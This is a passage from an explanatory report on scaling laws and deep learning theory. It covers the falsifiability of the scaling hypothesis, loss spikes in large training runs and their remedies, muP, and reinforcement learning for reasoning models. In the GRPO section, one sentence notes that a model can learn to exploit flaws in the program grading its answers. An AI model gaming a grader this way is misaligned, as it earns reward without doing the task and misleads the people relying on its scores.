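In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on new data falls as a power law of compute, and the strong one adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because a flattening curve would refute it, but they think it would interest few people if it had no connection with ability. Investors and researchers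 care about the strong hypothesis, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

They are right when the claim is only that some new ability will appear at some larger scale. No result could refute that claim, because a believer can always wait for the next model. PaLM's success in comparing word meanings looked like confirmation, but if PaLM had failed as GPT-3 did, nobody would have had to give up the claim.

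But a believer in scaling can leave unpredictability out of the claim. OpenAI's registered forecast for HumanEval could have failed, and part of it did. The threshold that Du and colleagues proposed would be wrong if another model trained on the same text reached a loss well below 2.2 and was still guessing on the exam questions. The strong hypothesis becomes testable once someone names the task, the score and the scale in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions this way, and the forecasters who have tried it have mostly stayed with abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

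Their second objection would remain even if forecasting improved. Psychologists trust an intelligence test partly because people who do well on one sort of problem tend to do well on others. Nobody has shown that this holds in the same way for language models, so even a correct forecast of a model's test score may be weak evidence of the ability that the test measures in people. A developer may predict a model's bar exam score to within a point and still not know whether the model can advise a client.

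### What an average hides

Forecasts get better when they cover many tasks at once. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work in which performance on single tasks was hard to predict but the average over dozens of benchmarks followed a clear trend. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then scored 174, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That was above the trend and beat the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled the new score a few days later.

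So for two years, extending the line gave a good idea of the general level of the best models, and the miss in November 2026 was on the low side. This is good evidence for the optimists' expectation that models would keep getting more capable. It is weaker evidence that loss predicts ability, because the line is plotted against calendar time, not loss. The rise reflects larger budgets, better data and new training methods, and the index can't separate their effects.

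An average can also change smoothly while the abilities it combines change abruptly. If an index covers 100 abilities, each of which a model either has or lacks, and the best models gain one a month, the index rises in an almost perfect line. A forecaster could confidently predict twelve more abilities within a year without knowing which twelve. The index can even rise while models lose an ability, as long as they gain enough others. It also includes only abilities for which somebody has written a test.

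An investor who wants to know whether next year's models will be generally more useful can work with the average, but a regulator who wants to know whether the next model can help someone build a weapon needs a forecast for that one ability. If earlier models show no trace of it, the regulator has no trend to extrapolate from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such abilities easier to forecast. For now, the regulator has to wait for the finished model and test it.

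## What have failed and unstable training runs cost, and did theory cure them?

The third premise of the argument against theory was that developers can carry a training recipe to each new scale without knowing why it works. But the scaling curves describe runs that went well. In some large runs, the loss falls smoothly for weeks and then jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. Many spikes pass within a few steps and do no harm. After a bad one, the loss stays high and engineers have to restart training from a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model.

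Repeating a training step takes more compute in a larger model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open language models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, about 24 billion of them active for any one token. In that model's deepest rollback, the team discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, those steps took 2 × 10²² operations, nearly as many as OpenAI used to train the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but less than 1 per cent of the whole run.

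### Broken machines and diverging losses

Meta trained OPT-175B, its open counterpart to GPT-3, on 992 graphics chips at the end of 2021, and later released a 114-page logbook by the engineers on call. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and that the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. *OPT-175B*, a profile of the run, estimates that training was under way only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

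A theory of learning would not keep chips from failing, so these losses are not evidence for or against the need for one. Engineers have automated most of the repair work. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 newer chips, it counted 419 failures in 54 days, and software recovered from about 99 per cent of them.

OPT-175B's loss also diverged repeatedly. The team usually responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. It noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the numbers in the network's last layer grew sharply, so it looked for checkpoints after which they would shrink again. It also tightened gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, by lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.3. It tried a simpler optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates), but progress soon stalled and it switched back. Before the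 run, the team had dropped parts of its dataset because they seemed to cause sudden jumps in the gradients of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The team did all this by trial and error, for a run that took 4.3 × 10²³ operations.

### Is bad data to blame?

Google saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, its model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it. Google's team also trained on the same batches from other checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur, so a batch that triggers a spike in one version of the model can be harmless to another. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) start from this finding in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*.

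Chen's team found that, in smaller models, skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike. Leaving out the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well.

The K2-Horizon runs provide a further check, because the team trained two pairs of models on identical batches in the same order.

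| Model | Batches | Spikes | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | first order | 509 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | first order | 105 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 3.7 billion | second order | 226 | 1 | 453 |
| 36 billion (4.7 billion active) | second order | 33 | 5 | 2,072 |

The spike counts include stretches of training that the team later discarded. In each pair, the smaller model had five to seven times as many spikes on the same text, so the text alone cannot explain the spikes. Size alone cannot explain them either, although the 375-billion-parameter model needed the most rollbacks per step.

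In that largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 shortly before step 200,000. The monitoring software resumed training from a checkpoint some fifty steps earlier, but the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that got back to that point. Training got past it only after the engineers went back about 3,500 steps. It then got stuck a little later, and the software resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a person intervened. The size of the gradient gave little warning, because it rose only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

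### The stability threshold

The oldest explanation of diverging losses comes from the simple valley described earlier, where each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ and training diverges once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.01 the threshold is 200:

- If λ = 199, the factor is −0.99. Each step overshoots the bottom but lands slightly closer to it. After 500 steps the loss, which depends on the square of the distance, is about 1/23,000 of what it was.
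- If λ = 201, the factor is −1.01. Each step lands slightly further away, and after 500 steps the loss is about 21,000 times what it was.

In real networks that train on very large batches, the curvature tends to climb to this threshold and hover there. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability in 2021. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes how this can produce a loss spike that resolves without intervention. The loss rises sharply when the curvature passes the threshold, and falls again once the oscillations have moved the parameters into a flatter region.

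*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows the effect with two parameters. Its loss, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², is zero along a valley where w₁w₂ = 1. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest, at 2, where both parameters equal 1, and grows further out. With a learning rate of 0.95, the stability threshold is a curvature of 2.11. If training starts where the curvature is above that threshold, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and training then settles where the curvature is 2.01. The paper calls it an open question whether the loss spikes of large language models arise this way.

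Most developers of large models have used the optimizer Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of how large its gradients have recently been. The threshold then applies to a rescaled curvature and is about 38/η with common settings. Adam can also become unstable because this average lags behind the gradients. If they suddenly grow, Adam divides by too small a number and takes steps that are too long until the average catches up. The *COPUS* team saw spikes of this kind whenever it increased the batch size and, with it, the learning rate. In Cohen's experiments, averaging over a shorter period prevented the spikes, but the curvature then kept rising. Large runs prompted Igor Molybog and colleagues to publish a theory of Adam's instability in 2023. Wortsman and colleagues think the moving threshold may explain the periodic spikes in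 those runs.

This theory explains why OPT's engineers could rescue their run by lowering the learning rate, since a lower rate raises the curvature at which training becomes unstable. But the engineers found that fix without the theory. It could not have saved them a rollback, because it could not predict when the curvature of a 175-billion-parameter network would become too large.

### Attention scores that grow too large

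Other failures have a more specific cause in the attention layers, which let a transformer use earlier text. For each token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query and multiplies it with a key for every token so far. This gives scores, or attention logits, which softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. A difference of 10 between two scores makes one weight about 22,000 times the other. If the scores become very large, each token draws on a single other token and the layer can hardly learn. The scores can grow fast because doubling both the queries and the keys quadruples them.

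Google researchers had this problem with a 22-billion-parameter image model. They solved it with query-key normalization, or QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them. For queries and keys of 128 numbers each, this limits the scores to about 11, apart from any scaling factor the network learns.

Few people can afford to cause training failures in large models just to study them. Wortsman's team therefore looked for the same failures in small models, and found that a high learning rate was enough to produce them. The remedies used in large models also worked in small ones. With QK-Norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained stably at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal values. muP, the rule for carrying settings to wider networks, kept the best learning rate steady across widths, but QK-Norm was still needed.

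They then tried to predict a failure. Every model whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass that mark at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it without QK-Norm, and it diverged as predicted. The same approach revealed a little-known problem with Adam, which adds a tiny constant to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. As models grew, their gradients shrank until this constant was no longer negligible. Reducing it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

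This is the "better empiricism" that Rahimi and Recht had asked for, and a university can afford it. It covers only part of the problem because the team studied losses that diverge slowly, not sudden spikes.

### The remedy Marin did without

A remedy doesn't help developers who don't know they need it. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025. On most days one person kept the run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The team reused the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model. That model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without QK-Norm. In its log of the episode, the team admitted that it knew QK-Norm was a good idea but "thought it wasn't a **necessary** idea".

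The loss spiked far more in the 32-billion-parameter run than in the earlier ones. According to Marin's retrospective, the engineers first clipped the gradients harder, then clipped the updates, then skipped any step with an unusually large update. The spikes became milder but did not stop, and after 80,000 steps the engineers could no longer control them. Rebuilding the optimizer's records kept the run stable for only a few thousand steps. Switching to Muon, a newer optimizer, did not help, though the team says it had no time to tune it properly. Finally, the engineers added QK-Norm and continued training from the existing weights. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked like that again.

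This is a before-and-after comparison on one model, so it is good evidence but not a controlled experiment. *QK-Norm*, a short guide to the technique, notes a similar weakness in the well-known OLMo 2 comparison, where the developers added QK-Norm and moved other normalization layers at the same time. Marin's engineers add that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so careful tuning may sometimes be enough.

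The Chinese company Moonshot AI could not use QK-Norm for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, because its compressed form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use. In medium-sized tests with Muon, attention scores soon exceeded 1,000. Cutting off the scores afterwards was not enough, as *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains, because the underlying products kept growing. The team therefore devised QK-Clip. After each step, the program finds the largest score S in each attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention. If S exceeds a limit τ, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by

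√(τ/S)

With τ = 100 and S = 400, both sets of weights shrink by half and the largest score returns to 100. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary, reports that clipping affected 12.7 per cent of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps and then stopped without intervention.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens with QK-Clip and "zero loss spike", but nobody trained a second trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip for comparison. *Foundation Model Engineering* notes that DeepSeek-V3, released before QK-Clip existed, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rollback.

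### Drift and rounding errors

The scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens can grow out of control as well. Google's engineers noticed this while training PaLM and added a penalty called z-loss. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the penalty is

0.0001 × (ln Σ e^(zᵢ))²

which keeps the scores from drifting far from zero. Many developers adopted it, yet it was not obvious why it should help. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 300 to all of them changes no probability at all.

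Other researchers had already traced the drift to Adam, as Chen and colleagues explain. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if it was the token that came next. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero, and plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the last layer's weights over all tokens. Adam divides each token's gradient by a different number, so the sum is no longer zero and the average drifts.

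Chen's team traced the harm to rounding. To save time and memory, developers do most calculations in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Suppose two tokens have scores of 3 and 2, which makes the first about 2.7 times as likely as the second. If both scores drift up by 300, they should be 303 and 302. But bfloat16 numbers of that size are two apart, so the computer rounds 303 to 304. The first token is now about 7.4 times as likely as the second.

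To test this, the team trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, and varied only the precision of the last layer. The loss diverged earliest at the lowest precision and somewhat later at the standard precision. With 32-bit numbers, it did not diverge in any of five runs. Such failures are especially expensive because they come late, after the run has looked healthy for a long time. Two remedies kept the rounding errors small: z-loss, and subtracting the average from the weights after each step. A new remedy that follows from the analysis also kept them small. It trains the last layer with a version of gradient descent that does not rescale each token separately, and uses Adam for the rest of the model. In models with 404 million parameters, this method stayed stable at the highest learning rate tested, at which every version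 that used Adam for the last layer failed.

Here mathematics explained an existing remedy and suggested another, but it did so four years after PaLM and so far only in small models at exaggerated learning rates. Chen's team warns that the results may not apply to spikes that arise naturally in large models.

### Cures without an explanation

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports recurring spikes in training the larger version of DeepSeek's next flagship model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Rollbacks stopped them only temporarily. The spikes always coincided with extreme values in the model's mixture-of-experts layers, where a router sends each token through a few of several hundred small networks. The router seemed to make these values worse.

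Two changes helped. In the first, the router chooses experts using slightly older parameters than the rest of the model. This makes training about 20 per cent slower, so the software switches it on only for a while after a spike. The second cuts off certain values inside the experts at 10 or −10. The DeepSeek team describes both as practical discoveries and calls a theoretical understanding of why they work "an open question".

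### Was missing theory the real cost?

| Remedy | Where it came from | Is there an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling back, skipping batches | Trial and error | Partial: some versions of the model are more fragile than others |
| QK-Norm | Measurements on a failing run, later controlled experiments | Yes for why it helps, less so for why scores grow |
| z-loss | Observation during PaLM's training | Yes, in small models |
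| QK-Clip | Diagnosis of the same fault, plus simple algebra | As for QK-Norm |
| DeepSeek's two changes | Trial and error | No |
| Separate optimizer for the last layer | Mathematical analysis | Yes, but untested in large models |

Diagnosis thus helped a good deal in finding the remedies that rescued large runs, while theory, in the sense of calculating behaviour in advance, helped little. QK-Norm did not fit Moonshot's model, but Moonshot could design a substitute because people knew that attention scores were the problem. That would have been difficult if it had known only that QK-Norm tends to help.

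Instability also seems to have wasted little training directly compared with other failures. Marin lost some thousands of steps to failed rescue attempts, but faulty data in the final phase forced it to discard and repeat 32,000 steps, or about a trillion tokens. Test questions from a mathematics benchmark had got into the training data in an unusual format, which made the model much worse at the same questions in their standard format. A poor shuffling method had also grouped similar texts together, so the training loss jumped near the end and stayed up, much as it would in a failed run. The loss on separate test data did not change, because the model was fine and only the training text had changed. Better checks on the data would have prevented both mistakes.

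Theory might have helped Marin with the earlier decision about whether to use QK-Norm. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly, one with 32 billion did not, and nobody could have calculated which ones needed QK-Norm. The practical answer is to put it in every model, since it adds little computation. That works until a new attention design is incompatible with it, as happened at Moonshot, or a new kind of layer fails in a way it doesn't prevent, as happened at DeepSeek.

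So the premise is false as stated, because recipes that worked at one scale or for one design have failed at the next. But in each of these cases engineers got the run going again without a theory of why it had failed, which supports a weaker version of the premise. Engineers probably succeed less often than the published record suggests, since companies write technical reports about the models they release and seldom about the runs they abandon.

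## Has theory helped anyone train a large model?

Engineers mostly fixed failing training runs without a theory, but they may have needed one to choose the settings for successful runs. A learning rate that suits a small network can make training fail in a large one, and large networks are too expensive to tune by trial and error. The best candidate for a theory that helped is maximal update parameterization (muP), a set of rules for changing a network's settings as it gets wider. Theorists derived it by studying networks of infinite width.

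### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

The width n of a layer is the number of units in it. Each unit in the next layer adds up n numbers. If these are independent and as often positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the size of the sum grows as √n. If nearly all of them have the same sign, it grows as n. For 10,000 numbers of size 1, the sum is about 100 in the first case and close to 10,000 in the second.

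Very wide networks are in some ways simpler than narrow ones, because the accidents of individual units average out. Take a network with one hidden layer and the output

f(x) = s × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where the sum runs over the n hidden units, wᵢ and aᵢ are the weights into and out of unit i, φ is the nonlinear function, and s is a scaling factor that the designer chooses. Suppose training needs to change the output by about 1, and every unit changes its own term by δ in the useful direction. The output then changes by s × n × δ.

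Before training, the terms are random and add up to about √n, so the natural choice is s = 1/√n, which gives the output an ordinary size. Training then changes the output by √n × δ, so δ = 1/√n is enough. With 10,000 units, each has to change by only one hundredth. In the limit of infinite width, the units do not change, but the network still fits its data, just as a weighted sum of fixed features would. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that theorists can then calculate the whole course of training from a single function, the neural tangent kernel. This function measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Real networks differ from this limit because their features do change during training.

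With s = 1/n, the output changes by δ, so each unit has to change by about 1 no matter how many units there are. Features therefore change even in an infinitely wide network. Several groups worked this out around 2018. They called it the mean-field limit, a term from physics, because they only had to follow the distribution of the units instead of each unit. At first they could do this only for networks with one hidden layer.

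Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, extended the analysis to deep networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. In this framework, each setting is a constant times a power of the width n, such as η = η₀ × n^c for the learning rate, and the goal is to find which powers still work as n goes to infinity. Yang and Edward Hu proved in 2021 that if training neither diverges nor stalls, the features either stay fixed, as with the neural tangent kernel, or change, as in the mean-field limit. Only one set of powers, called muP, lets every layer learn as much as it can without training diverging.

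### The rule for a hidden layer

The version for Adam is the one that matters for language models. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) derives it informally. Consider the weights between two hidden layers of width n, and suppose their inputs have a size of about 1.

Before training, the weights are random, so the n products of weight and input mostly cancel, and their sum is only about √n times the size of a typical product. If the inputs are about 1, weights of size 1/√n therefore give a sum of about √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width n.

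The changes that training makes are not random. Each update is built from the inputs the layer received, so when similar inputs come in again, the products of change and input tend to have the same sign and add up to something proportional to n. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so one step changes every weight by about η. The layer's output therefore changes by about n × η. To keep that the same at every width, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n:

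η(n) = η(n₀) × n₀/n

Suppose an engineer finds that 0.01 is the best learning rate at width 256. A network of width 4,096 is 16 times wider, so its hidden layers need a learning rate of 0.01/16 = 0.000625. If the engineer kept 0.01, a single step could change a unit's sum by about 41 instead of 2.6.

Other layers need different rules. The learning rate for the layer that turns tokens into vectors stays the same as the network gets wider, because the number of terms in each of its sums does not depend on the width. The last layer needs the 1/n rule and much smaller starting weights. An engineer who lowers one learning rate for the whole network protects the hidden layers, but the token vectors hardly change during training. Yang's team found that a very wide network with standard settings, even at its best single learning rate, did worse than one with muP.

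The earlier proofs covered plain stochastic gradient descent. For Adam the team offered this intuition and promised a formal treatment later.

### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, tested the rule by training a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They chose its settings using a smaller model with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. They trained this smaller model 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. About a fifth of these runs diverged. The learning rate and the size of the starting weights mattered most, and the team left most other settings at their defaults.

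All 467 runs together used about 7 per cent as much compute as the main run, which trained the large model on 300 billion tokens. The same search at full size would have taken nearly eleven times as much compute as the main run.

They had already tried the method on BERT, an older kind of language model, with settings tuned on a model of 13 million parameters.

| Target model | Loss with earlier settings | Small model's settings copied without muP | Small model's settings copied with muP |
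|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 1.995 | training diverged | 1.970 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 1.731 | training diverged | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 2.03 | no result given | 1.98 |

The new GPT-3 model performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result overstates what muP achieved, because the comparison had two faults, which the team disclosed. The team mistakenly retrained the baseline with an older way of representing word positions. The muP model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit but trained the baseline in 16-bit. Either difference could account for part of the gap between the muP model and the baseline. The BERT rows are better evidence, because copying the settings there worked only with muP.

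Yang's team also used the rule in reverse, to go from a large model to a small one. Training had repeatedly diverged for a separate project's model with 6 billion parameters. The team translated its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, and training diverged there too. They then experimented on the small model and found settings that fixed the problem.

They could not explain why the method is so useful. For settings to transfer from a small model to a large one, the best learning rate must stop changing at a fairly small width, but the loss must keep improving well beyond that width, or there would be no point in training the large model. The theory describes what happens at infinite width but not how quickly networks approach that behavior as they get wider. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and roughly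 determine the best settings.

### Deeper networks

Developers make networks deeper as well as wider, and theorists have proposed two ways to adjust for depth. Each layer in a transformer adds its result to a running total. To keep that total from growing with the number of layers, L, designers can multiply each result by 1/√L, which suits results that partly cancel, or by 1/L, which suits results that add up. Yang and others had argued that 1/√L works best in practice and that settings can't truly transfer between networks of different depths with either multiplier.

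Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested both and found that with 1/L the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128, slightly more than the 126 in the largest Llama 3 model. In models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, their version, CompleteP, reached the same loss as ordinary muP with about 12 per cent less compute for networks of the best shape and 34 per cent less for very deep ones. They also found that the exact learning rate mattered less when they trained on the amount of text that Chinchilla recommends, so the benefit may be smaller in real runs than in short experiments.

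Theory had narrowed the choice to a few options, but a theoretical argument favored the wrong one. Dey's team chose the right one, 1/L, by experiment, though they also had a theoretical reason to expect that result. Only with 1/L does every layer keep learning new features as the network gets deeper.

### Who uses it, and where it fails

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers used variants of muP for several models with published recipes, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the best-known commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used muP, and the GPT-4 report cites the paper by Yang's team. OpenAI has not said that it used muP for GPT-4, but if it did, theory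 helped it forecast the model's loss, because the forecast depended on small and large runs behaving alike.

Smaller projects use it because they lack the resources to tune every model. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for slow calculations in particle physics, gives this reason. In *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), the best learning rate for models with half a million parameters was also best at larger sizes for all three designs tested.

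However, a method that makes the best learning rate more stable across model sizes can still give a higher loss. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), the best learning rate varied by a factor of 5 between models of 10 million and 500 million parameters under the default settings, and by a factor of 2 under muP, but the default settings gave a lower loss at every size.

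The most serious challenge comes from a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, set muP against a formula that they had fitted to experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters:

learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of tokens lowers the fitted learning rate by about 22 per cent. The researchers then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model using the fitted learning rate clearly beat the model using muP on exam questions in English and Chinese.

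They also looked for the problem muP is supposed to solve and did not find it. With a single learning rate, all layers changed at similar speeds, and tuning the rate separately for each kind of layer did not noticeably help. This is evidence against muP at commercially important sizes. But their models were mixtures of experts, so they had to combine muP with extensions from several other papers, and the fault may lie in one of those extensions.

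### Does it work for the reason given?

Kosson's team found that muP can succeed even though its central assumption soon fails. The derivation assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs and that the weights do not. In language models with up to a billion parameters, this held only briefly at the start of training. Each update averages over about a million tokens, most of them unrelated to any given input, so the tokens' effects largely cancel. The weights also come to consist mainly of past updates, so they are no longer random. From then on, an update should be the same fraction of the weights at every width, but muP makes that fraction smaller in wide networks.

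Weight decay corrects this. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where λ is another hyperparameter. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth caused by updates, and the relative size of the updates then depends only on ηλ. In the example above, muP cuts η from 0.01 to 0.000625. If λ stays at 0.1, ηλ falls by a factor of 16, and learning rates transferred poorly in the team's experiments when ηλ fell in this way. Raising λ to 1.6 keeps ηλ at 0.001, and learning rates transferred well when ηλ was held constant. But when ηλ is constant, weight decay gradually cancels muP's correction.

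The remaining effect of muP is a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues got most of muP's benefit by strengthening the usual learning-rate warm-up and changing its shape. Lengthening the warm-up alone did not work. They still recommend muP with the adjusted weight decay as a practical method.

So theorists derived a useful rule from an argument that holds only for the first part of training. Engineers had noticed that the adjusted weight decay worked better before anyone could explain why, and Yang's team had listed weight decay among the settings that muP does not transfer. But the better explanation is also theoretical, and uses the same kind of calculation with more realistic assumptions.

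### Other candidates

Theory also suggested some optimizers, which experiments then showed to work. Adam treats every weight separately, while Shampoo (2018) and Muon (2024) use the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. A few directions often dominate an ordinary update, so Muon changes each update to act about equally strongly in all directions. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses Muon for the weight matrices and a form of Adam for everything else. Simon and colleagues count Shampoo and Muon as theoretically motivated, but they also call it "fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others.

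Developers settled on learning-rate schedules before theory explained them. Many now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it at the end because, as Zhou and colleagues explain, this lets them decide late when to stop. In 2025 Fabian Schaipp and colleagues showed that the loss under such schedules closely resembles a bound from convex optimization, the theory of losses shaped like a single bowl, which was surprising because the loss of a neural network has no such shape. They then used the bound to choose learning rates for models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, and the models improved. The theory has therefore produced some practical advice, though so far only for small models.

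Theory and measurement are harder to separate in the choice of batch size. Larger batches let developers finish in fewer steps, but beyond some point they waste computation. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI described the trade-off with a simple model:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples processed. S_min and E_min are the smallest values that could reach the same loss. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A short calculation gives the form of the curve, but developers have to measure its constants.

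The clearest case of theory coming first is the diffusion model, the method behind many image generators. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea from the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Noise gradually destroys an image, and a network learns to reverse the process step by step. The theory gives developers a task to train the network on, but it does not explain how the network learns that task, which was the complaint made in 2017.

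### Could engineers have found muP without the theory?

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan replied to Simon and colleagues in *Quick Paper Review* that even muP is weak evidence for the value of theory. Chan argued that people could have found such rules by experiment or by rough calculations with toy models. Chan added that, according to deep learning engineers, academic theories of this kind had not been useful in practice for language models.

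The point about toy models is partly right. The derivation above takes a few lines, and Yang's team published the rule for Adam without a proof. But a calculation with a toy model is still theory, of the kind physicists use all the time, so the objection applies more to heavy mathematics than to theory itself. A short derivation is also much easier to find once the answer is known. The simplest calculation, for a network with random weights, leads to the 1/√n scaling but doesn't describe what happens once training starts. Theorists had to analyse training itself to discover that features stay fixed during training in one limit but not in the other.

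Finding the rule by experiment would have been harder than Chan suggests. Engineers had long used lower learning rates for larger models, but muP sets the learning rate and the size of the starting weights separately for three kinds of layer. Engineers who tried just three powers of the width for each of these six settings would have 729 combinations to test, each at several widths. But Zhou's team got better results with one fitted learning rate, so engineers may not need all six settings.

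One reader told Chan that even coarse theoretical results are useful because they help researchers tell which properties of a model come from the learning process and which from the data. Chan replied that toy models of how networks store features had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, since at least one leading company used techniques derived from those models.

A few days later, Chan took back part of the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought muP was the work of one brilliant person, but learned from further reading that Yang had built on earlier research at Google into how signals pass through random networks. Chan wrote that a tradition that builds on its own results and makes predictions that experiments confirm deserves more credit, but still described muP as the main or only concrete application of deep learning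 theory.

OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3 in 2020, before muP existed, so scaling did not need muP to get started. muP later offered a cheaper way to choose settings, but the Shanghai results suggest that a developer who can pay for enough small experiments may do as well or better with a fitted formula. What engineers told Chan conflicts with the hints about GPT-4, Grok-2 and Llama 4, and neither is strong evidence of how much the leading companies rely on such rules.

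## Did reasoning models break the predictability of scaling?

The evidence that loss falls predictably comes from pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers have since used more and more compute for a later stage of training, reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this stage in o3 as in o1. The pretraining laws do not cover this stage, so researchers have to find new laws if the first premise of the argument against theory is to hold for reasoning models.

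### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers start from a pretrained model, which they often train first on some worked solutions. They then collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. In a common method called GRPO, training on one problem goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities.
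2. A program grades the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and ignores the reasoning.
3. The program subtracts the average grade from each attempt's grade. The difference is called the advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those of the others less probable.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody shows the model how to reason at this stage, but any habit that tends to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, becomes more common. A model can also learn to exploit a grader's flaws, which is a safety problem.

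A pretraining scaling law predicts the loss on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, which change as it improves. Developers measure the reward, usually the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 1 and may level off well below that. People also choose the problems, so the same model trained with the same compute can improve steeply on one set and little or not at all on another.

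### The first curves

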